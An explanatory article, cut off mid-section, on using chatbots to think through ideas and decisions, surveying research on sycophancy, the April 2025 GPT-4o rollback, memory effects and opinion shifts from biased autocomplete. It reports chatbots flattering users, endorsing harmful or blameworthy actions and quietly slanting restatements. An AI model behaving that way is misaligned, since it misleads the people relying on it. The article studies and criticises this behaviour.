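# Using AI as a thinking partner: reflection, validation loops and reality testing

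## What a chatbot does when you think out loud to it

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most people use one to find information or get a chore done, but many also use one to think. They type out a half-formed worry or plan, read the reply, and carry on from there. A chatbot used this way is a thinking partner, meaning that it helps people form, examine or develop their own ideas. Someone might want to see their rambling in clearer words, get help with a decision, or find the flaws in a business plan before putting money into it. Some people work out whole theories this way over weeks of conversation.

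In all of these uses, the user and the chatbot both contribute to the result, and it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. A person may become more confident in an idea because the chatbot gave a good reason for it, or only because the chatbot restated it in better prose. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how chatbots produce replies and why they tend to agree too much.

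### How common this is

Nobody has a clean count of how often people think out loud to chatbots. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work their largest category of use is "asking". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting an output or a finished task, and "expressing" as airing views or feelings without wanting anything back. The split in OpenAI's 2025 usage study was 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Thinking out loud can fall into any of these categories. For example, "Does this argument hold up?" is asking, and "turn my notes into an argument" is doing.

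Narrower categories account for smaller shares of chats. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reported that relationships, feelings and personal reflections made up 1.9% of the chats in that 2025 study, while "practical guidance", a very broad category, made up 28.3%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that roughly 6% of Claude conversations seek personal guidance.

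Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* comes closest to measuring this use. An AI interviewed 80,508 Claude users for it in December 2025. Asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for from it, 17.2% gave answers about a thinking partner or creative collaborator. They had volunteered to be interviewed by a chatbot, so the share is probably lower among users in general. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). One in ten adults use them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), as do one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew's list of purposes did not include testing or developing ideas. The available figures count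 different things (messages, conversations, people), so they can't be meaningfully averaged, but none of them suggests that thinking out loud to a chatbot is rare.

Anthropic (2026) let a Stanford University group study Claude conversations from April and May 2026 through a tool that hides the individual chats. The group found that in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction while Claude assisted. This is reassuring in some ways, but it also means that the user usually frames the problem.

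### How a reply comes out of the context

Behind the chat window sits a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply with tokens t1, t2, t3 and so on is therefore

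P(reply | context) = P(t1 | context) × P(t2 | context, t1) × P(t3 | context, t1, t2) × …

The context, which appears in every factor, is everything the model receives when it writes a reply: the conversation so far, hidden instructions from the developer, and any stored memory of the user. The network is normally the same for every user, so anything personal in a reply comes from the context.

This is why wording matters. A user who asks "Why is my co-founder losing interest?" has already put the loss of interest into the context, so the chatbot is more likely to explain it than to question it. Stating an opinion has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on the same arguments, poems and worked maths problems, first neutrally and then with a line such as "I really like the argument" added.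 The comments were warmer when the user claimed to like the piece and cooler when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being quite unsure, which cut accuracy by up to 27% (for Meta's Llama 2; OpenAI's GPT-4 was least affected).

Those assistants are long out of date, and newer ones differ widely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. With nothing else in the context, the share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Averaged over the models, the rate was 34.2% when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% when it showed a lot.

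Memory adds to this. Many chatbots keep notes about a user and place them in the context of later chats, and some people put together such a profile themselves. Newsday described a human-resources executive who uploaded a statement of personal values and the results of personality tests to make a "personal coach" for work problems and career decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. When a one-paragraph profile matching the user appeared directly before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions slightly lowered the rate, so the increase came from the information about the user rather than the length of the context.

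That experiment used synthetic personas, so it measured the models' sensitivity, not how often this happens to real people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Thirty-eight US college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and several models then answered requests for personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile distilled from the chats was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% increase from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect of memory seems to depend a good deal on the model.

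Jain and colleagues also distinguished agreeing with users from adopting their viewpoint. A model can explain a news story from a conservative or liberal angle to suit the reader without endorsing anything. In their data, this happened only when the model could work out the person's politics from the chats. Adopting a viewpoint is harder to notice than agreement because the reply contains no compliment or "you're right" to make the reader suspicious.

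### Restating, adding and judging

Suppose a user writes, "Our team keeps missing deadlines because nobody owns the schedule." A chatbot might answer that, as the user sees it, the problem is responsibility, not effort. From here on, "reflection" means restating a person's meaning in other words, as in this answer. The chatbot might then add that teams also run late when the people who estimate the work are not the people who do it. It might also judge the diagnosis, either by calling it sharp or by objecting that one person's impression is weak evidence for it.

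When a chatbot restates what users said, they can check whether they meant it, but they learn nothing about whether they are right. When it adds something, it makes a new claim, which may be false and which somebody can check. If it judges an idea, how far users can trust that judgement depends largely on how reliably the chatbot has said no when that was the right answer.

In practice, users easily mix them up because a single paragraph of a reply often does all of them in the same confident voice. Restatements also tend to strengthen what the user said. The user wrote "I sort of suspect", and the reply begins "You've noticed", which drops the hedge and adds a small judgement where the user expects only a restatement. Additions often take the user's premise for granted. Asked why a schedule with no owner causes delay, a chatbot will produce five good reasons. These look like five pieces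 of evidence for the diagnosis, but the chatbot would have produced the same five if the delay had a different cause.

A chatbot can also judge an idea without saying so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort replies into seven types, from strong challenge through soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutrality, omission and implicit validation to explicit validation. Omission and implicit validation are on the agreeing side of neutral, but a user who looks only for praise will miss them. In an omission, the chatbot leaves out a concern it should have raised. In implicit validation, it treats the claim as settled, for instance by helping to draft the email that announces the new schedule owner.

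### Rogers, ELIZA and current models

The idea that a listener can help by restating what a speaker says is older than computers that could do it. The American psychologist Carl Rogers made it a working method in the 1940s. In his client-centred therapy, the therapist mostly held back advice and diagnosis, and restated what the client seemed to mean and feel. Rogers later came to dislike the phrase "reflection of feelings" because it made the method sound like a trick of repetition. He described the purpose as checking whether the therapist had understood. On that reading, a restatement is a question about what the client means. The client is the authority on that, but not on whether they are right about a spouse or an employer.

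In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a therapist of this kind. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and used templates attached to them to build a reply. Given "I am unhappy about my work", a rule for "I am" could remove those words, change "my" to "your", and print "How long have you been unhappy about your work?" If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming odd. People nonetheless confided in the program. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that a secretary who had watched its development for months asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

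ELIZA could only loosely restate what a user typed. It had no facts about work or unhappiness and could not tell a sound argument from a bad one. Current models do more than substitute words. They take in the whole conversation, draw on what they learned from their training text, and can produce a counterexample or spot a missing step. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude, each linked to a particular word, that can become active while the model writes nothing related to that word. They describe this as the model thinking about a concept without writing about it.

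The ability to reason makes a current chatbot far more useful as a thinking partner, but it also lets the chatbot write a fluent, well-organised defence of a user's mistake. That is a worse failure than was possible with ELIZA, whose users could at most read too much into a question.

### Sycophancy and how training produces it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports. By this definition, it isn't sycophantic to agree with a user who is right, or to respect their preferences on matters that are theirs to decide.

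The standard explanation blames training on human ratings, and it goes like this:

1. A network learns to predict text from a very large collection of it (pre-training).
2. It trains further on examples of good replies to users' requests (supervised fine-tuning).
3. People read pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer.
4. Engineers train a second network, the preference model, to predict those choices and so to give any reply a score.
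5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

If the raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the preference model learns that preference too, and the last training step pushes the chatbot towards agreement. This can happen without anyone intending to make the chatbot flatter people.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias toward agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 label the pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choice. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, and truthfulness also helped. They then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions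 and scored them with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time.

For a few years researchers widely repeated this account, mostly without testing it against the earlier stages of training. Newer work has found a smaller role for preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had released from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the score in only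 four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social flattery, scores rose from 41% to 53% after pre-training to between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, since the model they followed was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

Human ratings also seem less to blame for chatbots' agreeableness than they did. In three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6 points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about morals or other people, raters in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two replies, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points.

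Developers also use AI models as raters, and the criteria these models write can reward agreement without being asked to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, and its criteria rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". A small model trained on criteria like these, for 20 values chosen because they looked risky, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on the opposite criteria.

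Yang and colleagues studied small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the big companies keep most of their training methods secret, so it would be rash to rule out human ratings as a cause. The 2023 mechanism is probably real, but it is probably not the main source in every model. The best-documented case from a commercial chatbot involves ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot began uncritically praising virtually any idea. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started to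 restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that users' stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

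Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the good results. It later said this was the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. This is the company's own account of its mistake, and it says only that the causes it names "may have played a part". Still, people who briefly tried an overly agreeable chatbot seemed to prefer it, so enjoying a conversation is very weak evidence that the chatbot judged the user's idea well.

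### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Reality testing means checking a belief against something independent of both the believer and the conversation that produced it, such as a paying customer, a measurement, or a colleague who has not seen the chat.

We can calculate how far any such check should move a belief. Suppose someone plans to open a repair shop and thinks, before looking into it, that the plan has a 20% chance of being sound. That starting probability is called the prior. Dividing the 20% chance that the plan is sound by the 80% chance that it isn't gives odds of 1 to 4.

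Now the planner asks local people to pay a deposit in advance, and enough of them do. Say that this would happen for 60% of sound plans and 15% of unsound ones (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 60 / 15 = 4. It multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%.

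Suppose the planner had instead asked a chatbot that approves of 90% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. If it approves, the likelihood ratio is 90 / 80 = 1.125, so the odds go from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability that the plan is sound rises from 20% to 22%. The increase is the same even if the approval runs to a page of excellent prose. Criticism from the same chatbot would change the probability more. It objects to 10% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of one half, which would lower the probability from 20% to 11%.

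## Having your own thinking restated

A chatbot can restate a bad idea as easily as a good one, so a restatement is no evidence of whether the idea is good. It can still be useful, because gaps in your thinking are easier to see when you read it in other words.

Current models can restate a short paragraph clearly, in a form the writer will mostly recognise. But the restatement may add points and leave others out, and people are bad at noticing these changes. Most of the work in using a restatement is finding them.

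### How to mark a restatement

1. Write your own view before opening the chat. A rough paragraph is enough, and it should keep its hedges and the bits that don't fit.
2. Paste it in and ask for a restatement with no verdict. For example: "Restate this in short numbered sentences. Don't judge it, advise me or add reasons. Where I'm unsure, stay unsure."
3. Mark each returned sentence. It is "mine" if the paragraph contains it, perhaps in other words. It is "implied by mine" if it has to be true given what the paragraph says. It is "added" if the whole paragraph could be true and the sentence still false. Split any sentence that is half one and half another.
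4. Go back to the paragraph and underline whatever did not come back.

Users have to make the marks by comparing the AI's restatement with their own original text. If they go by memory, a well-phrased sentence can easily feel like what they meant all along, and then they mark everything "mine". The main reason to write first is to have an original to compare with.

### A worked example

Suppose a chemistry teacher writes this:

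> I've taught chemistry for nine years and I sort of think I should take the job at the textbook publisher. The pay is about the same. I'm tired, but it was a bad year, two people left and I covered their classes. I like the kids, most days. My sister says I do this every June. They want an answer by the 20th and I keep thinking that if I say no I'll still be here at fifty.

Here is a restatement a chatbot might give, with the teacher's marks.

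| Restatement | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. You have taught chemistry for nine years and are leaning towards a job at a textbook publisher. | Mine | "Leaning towards" is a fair match for "sort of think I should". |
| 2. Pay does not favour either job. | Implied by mine | It follows from the pay being about the same. |
| 3. After nine years in the classroom, you are burned out. | Added | The paragraph has "tired" and puts it next to one bad year. |
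| 4a. You still enjoy your students, | Mine | But "most days" has gone. |
| 4b. but that is no longer enough to keep you there. | Added | The paragraph never weighs the students against anything. |
| 5. You worry that if you say no, you will still be there at fifty. | Mine | Close to the original. |
| 6. What you want is work that lets you keep growing. | Added | Someone who wanted a quieter job or a different town could have written the same paragraph. |
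| 7. You have until the 20th to decide. | Mine | Same fact. |

The underlining in the last step shows that the restatement omits two facts: the teacher covered for two colleagues who left, and the sister says this happens every June. These facts are the only evidence in the paragraph that the tiredness might pass. The restatement doesn't contradict them, so a reader looking for errors would miss the omission.

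The tidier wording also changes the meaning. "Tired" and "burned out" suggest different remedies (a holiday might fix the first), and sentence 3 ties the feeling to nine years of teaching when the teacher had tied it to one year. Sentence 6 extrapolates from a fear of staying to a desire for growth. The chatbot followed the instruction not to give a verdict, but its restatement makes a much stronger case for leaving than the teacher's paragraph did. This example deliberately shows every kind of change at once, and a good model with the instructions above would probably make fewer.

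An added sentence may well be true. The teacher might be burned out. But according to Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, people readily take outside descriptions, especially authoritative ones, into their picture of themselves, so it is safer to turn each addition into a question before deciding whether to keep it. For example, the teacher could ask, "Was I this tired last June, before the others left?" and check old messages for the answer.

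The restatement is also useful because the list format makes it easier to see that every reason given is for leaving the school and none is for wanting the publisher's job. The original paragraph had the same gap, but it was harder to notice. Aurin's essay *How Language Models Reshape Human Cognition Through Idealized Feedback* mostly warns that people mistake fluent wording for good reasoning, but it allows that a cleaner version can expose what vagueness had hidden. The essay has no data, and Aurin wrote it with a language model and admits to having accepted fluency as confirmation in the process.

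### Suggested words and changed opinions

The best evidence that people fail to notice added content comes from autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a sentence as someone types. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without one.

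Several of the same researchers, mostly at Cornell University, followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments most fully, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

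People who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had AI help again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it right afterwards, but neither made any difference. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News'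 *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These numbers may not apply directly to restatement. The researchers deliberately built in the bias and measured opinions only shortly after the writing. A suggestion also appears before the writer has finished the thought, whereas a restatement of a written paragraph comes after. Someone who starts chatting without having written down a view is probably closer to the autocomplete case. The failed warnings are most relevant to the marking procedure because they suggest that resolving to be careful offers little protection. Comparing two texts line by line takes less willpower, though these experiments did not test it.

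Mor Naaman, the Cornell information scientist who led the team, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the initial idea is his. The autocomplete experiments did not test that habit either, but another study from 2026 comes close to testing it.

### Thinking before or after consulting the model

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people in the US to play a city council member. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the town's water and offered a clean-up deal in return for an end to lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay defending a decision. They were given seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

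Participants were given either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o with all the documents loaded, for the first third of that time, some throughout, some for the last third and some never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards participants summarised as many documents as they could remember. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the deal.

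| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Documents recalled, 30 min | One-sidedness, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start scored clearly higher than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, and the paper's abstract says early access "impaired" performance. That wording is too strong, because no two groups' essay scores differed significantly at 30 minutes and the paper's results section calls the gap a trend. The data do support the conclusion that extra time helped some groups far more than others. Going from 10 to 30 minutes added 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot last and 3.0 for people who never had it,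 but only 1.2 for people who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it first.

The chat logs may help explain this. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies but put only 4.4 in their essays. With more time, they came up with only 0.07 more arguments that were not in the replies, while people who had the chatbot at the end came up with 1.8 more. Zhi and colleagues think early users became anchored to their first ideas. Most of those users had asked the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents, not to do the task for them.

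People with 30 minutes and no chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays. Those who got the chatbot last made about as many arguments and were significantly less one-sided. Eight of them had written only arguments against the deal, then added an average of 2.2 in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Additions can therefore be the most valuable thing a chatbot provides, as long as the writer has already written down a view and can tell which points came later. A restatement alone won't include them, so anyone who wants the other side has to ask for it separately. The most common use of late access was for confidence and reassurance (31%).

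Participants could not detect these effects in themselves. Their ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, no matter how much their actual scores differed.

This evidence applies only indirectly to the teacher. The participants had no prior opinion about an imaginary town, and everything they needed was in seven documents, while most of what matters to a career choice is in the teacher's head. But Zhi and colleagues cite earlier experiments that point the same way. In one, an AI explanation helped students most when they had tried the maths problem first. In another, people who had a chatbot throughout a creative writing task produced ideas that were less original than those of people who got it halfway through. Writing first seems a good default when there is time, as there usually is with a career choice.

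### Tools built for reflection

An ordinary chat window makes marking awkward because the user's original paragraph soon scrolls out of sight. At Swinburne University of Technology, Kimm and Tan (2025) built ChatGraPhT, which shows a conversation as a map of linked boxes. Users can branch off from any earlier reply, merge two branches, or edit an old message, which updates everything after it. One AI agent writes the replies while another monitors the whole map and suggests patterns or gaps to think about.

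In the first of Kimm and Tan's three prototypes, each branch sent the model only the messages leading back to the start of the conversation, so a user could try a different line of thought without the first one influencing the reply. The second showed the conversation on a map, and they found that keeping the opening message in view reminded them how much it had shaped what followed. These ideas are sensible but have almost no evidence behind them so far. Only Kimm and Tan tried the prototypes in the study, and they used them to discuss questions such as how to improve their own design practice.

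A tool can also ask questions without restating the answers. Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, tested one with nine children aged 9 to 13 at a robot-building summer camp. A fixed script asked each child about goals, plans and feelings. After each open answer, a small language model judged whether the child had said enough and, if not, wrote a follow-up question, up to three times. One child wanted a robot to walk and talk and planned to do it "by coding", so the model asked which coding skills or tools that would take.

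The average answer grew from 2.59 words to 3.55 after a follow-up, but the study had nine children, who each spent about six minutes with the tool, and no comparison group. Results varied widely, and some children's answers got shorter. Follow-up questions can also introduce new content. When one child mentioned working on the robot's hair, the model asked how the hair might connect to walking and talking, which the researchers counted as out of context. One child eventually gave a lengthy reply telling the robot to leave them alone.

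The artist Michelle Huang gave her old diaries to a language model so that she could talk to her younger self, a project that the philosopher Lucy Osler discusses in *Talking to Myself With AI* (2026). It was one person's artwork and measured nothing, but it raises the question of whose thoughts the replies express. Cybernetic Forests' *Synthesizing Introspection* objects that the replies come from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Reddit and Twitter, not from the younger Huang. This is about half right, because the model learned to write from such text, but the diaries were in its context and also shaped its replies.

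### Is the chatbot a mirror?

People often call a chatbot a mirror, but they disagree about what it reflects. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, described AI systems to New Humanist (2024) as "mathematical mirrors of our minds". In *Inaugural Lecture*, she compares the learning algorithm to polished glass, data to the light that falls on it, and the reply to the reflected image. Most of that light comes from the people whose writing is in the training data, so users largely see a composite of other people.

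The teacher's added sentences fit Vallor's comparison well. "Burned out" and "keep growing" are stock phrases of career advice, and thousands of people who wrote a similar paragraph could have got them back. The comparison also accounts for the teacher's part, because a prompt is like new light falling on the same mirror. It explains less well why the two missing facts were both reasons to stay. In a passage quoted in the review *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Vallor writes that the view in such mirrors is "always both narrower and shallower than the realities they reflect", but that would be equally true if the facts had gone missing at random.

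Vallor also argues that a reflection of a mind is not a mind and does not think. Whether or not Vallor is right, the teacher has to check sentence 6.

Matthew Nour, a psychiatrist and AI researcher at Oxford University, has a simpler account that explains the omissions better. He calls a chatbot a "distorted mirror" in Oman Observer's *Next time you consult an AI chatbot, remember one thing*, a reprint of a New York Times article. In his account, the model returns users' own thoughts with a flattering gloss, while they think they are getting a neutral view. The teacher was leaning towards leaving, and the restatement left out exactly the facts that weighed against it. Nour's account explains sentence 6 less well, because the paragraph contains no thought about growth to distort.

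Users can test which kind of change they are seeing. The teacher could write the same facts again, this time leaning towards staying, and ask for a restatement in a fresh conversation. If the bad year and the sister's remark now reappear, the distortion follows the user's lean, as Nour would expect. If the line about growth is still there, it is probably a stock phrase. Two flatmates in the same article accidentally ran a similar test when they asked ChatGPT opposite questions about how to split the rent, and it told each of them they were right. This is only one anecdote, and ChatGPT was judging their views rather than restating them. Nour suggests presenting the view as a friend's, which might remove some of the incentive to please.

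In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that the important part is the interaction between the person and the chatbot. The argument draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they use. In the best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease keeps addresses in a notebook, and the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. For Osler, the degree to which a tool becomes part of someone's thinking depends, among other things, on how much they trust it, how personal it is and how constantly they use it. A chatbot can be trusted, personal and in constant use. Unlike a notebook, it also answers, so its agreement can feel like another person confirming how things are.

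On this view, false beliefs can arise either when the chatbot introduces an error or when the user brings one that the chatbot accepts and builds on. Osler gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that their mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault. The chatbot accepts this account of the family situation and suggests hiring a lawyer.

The marking test catches only what the chatbot adds, so it can miss the teacher's own mistakes. Suppose the teacher is wrong about the pay because the publisher's pension is much worse. Sentence 2 of the restatement repeats the mistake, and the teacher correctly marks it "implied by mine", but it now looks a little more official. Osler doubts that less sycophantic models will solve this, because a chatbot usually can't check what people say about their own lives. The teacher has to check the sentences marked "mine" elsewhere, in this case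 by reading the contract.

The theory holds that a belief that arises this way is shared between the teacher and the chatbot. It could equally belong to the teacher alone, with the chatbot only prompting it, as a horoscope might. The marked example cannot settle which is right, and Osler accepts that readers may reject the theory and still take the practical point. But the theory describes well what happens next. If the teacher replies "Yes, I'm burned out, so what should I do?", the phrase is now in the teacher's own message, and perhaps in the chatbot's stored memory. The next restatement will include it, and the teacher, comparing it with what they wrote, will correctly mark it "mine". So the teacher has to mark the first restatement before replying, and check later ones against the first paragraph.

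## Talking through a conflict or a personal decision

A teacher who is wrong about a salary can check the contract, but there is no equivalent document for a quarrel. When a user tells a chatbot what a sister or a boss did, the one person who could correct the story isn't there. The Next Web (2026) reported that Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, discovered that her boyfriend had been venting to ChatGPT about their relationship and had written that he wasn't proud of her. Any advice he got was based only on his side of the story.

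Even an adviser with no urge to please would have this problem. People usually tell a story in which they look right, whether or not they are. Suppose a fair listener would side with 90% of people who are in the right and 70% of people who aren't (the numbers are invented). The listener's support would then be very weak evidence that someone is in the right, with a likelihood ratio of 90 / 70, or about 1.3. A less sycophantic model wouldn't change this, because it still wouldn't have all the facts.

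Bad advice about people is also hard to catch afterwards. A user who gets the wrong capital of France from a chatbot will eventually come across the right one. But if the chatbot advises against an apology and the friendship cools, the user can't find out what apologizing would have done, and the friend's coldness may be just what the chatbot predicted. Personal decisions have a milder version of the same problem, since someone who turns down a job can't see how it would have gone.

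### How often chatbots take the user's side

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, heard from undergraduates that their peers were asking chatbots for relationship advice and having them draft break-up texts, according to WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in March 2026, is the largest study of chatbots' replies. It measured how often a reply endorses what the user did or plans to do, which is different from agreeing with what the user says. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts what the user said while flattering them.

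They tested 11 models on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In all of these, readers had decided that the poster was.
- 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

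On the advice requests, the models endorsed users' actions in about 87% of cases, more than twice as often as human advisers, who did so in 39%. The paper's abstract gives this difference as "49% more often than humans" (the body has 48%), but the figure is in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated it as a relative increase, reporting that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%.

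The 87% figure also needs careful interpretation because it excludes most of the replies. Human checkers could reliably tell clear approval from clear disapproval, but they often disagreed about vaguer replies, so the researchers set those aside. The appendix to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the counts for each model. Across all replies, including the vague ones, the models clearly approved in about 25% of cases and clearly objected in about 3%. Human advisers approved in 12% and objected in 19%. The models approved more often than the humans, but the bigger difference is that they hardly ever objected. The human answers may also be blunter than a friend's would be, since many were top-voted Reddit comments.

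The r/AmITheAsshole test used only posts that readers had judged against the poster, so the human rate of clearing the poster was 0%. Asked for a one-word verdict, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top comment explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", as The Decoder also reported.

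These should have been easy cases, since Reddit's readers also had only the poster's side and still saw the fault in it. If we take their verdicts as correct, we can calculate how much weight to give a chatbot's judgment when it clears someone. It clears 51% of people who are in the wrong and at most 100% of people who are in the right, so the likelihood ratio is at most 100 / 51, or about 2. A user who starts out 50% sure of being in the right should end up at most 66% sure. The user's confidence should be lower still in conflicts where they have left out the damning fact.

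On the harmful statements, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The rate ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models are all old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### What the approval does to people

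The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit dilemmas. In all four, GPT-4o had cleared the poster and Reddit users had not. In one, a man visiting his brother at Christmas tells the family that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants then read a reply that either cleared the poster or said the poster was in the wrong.

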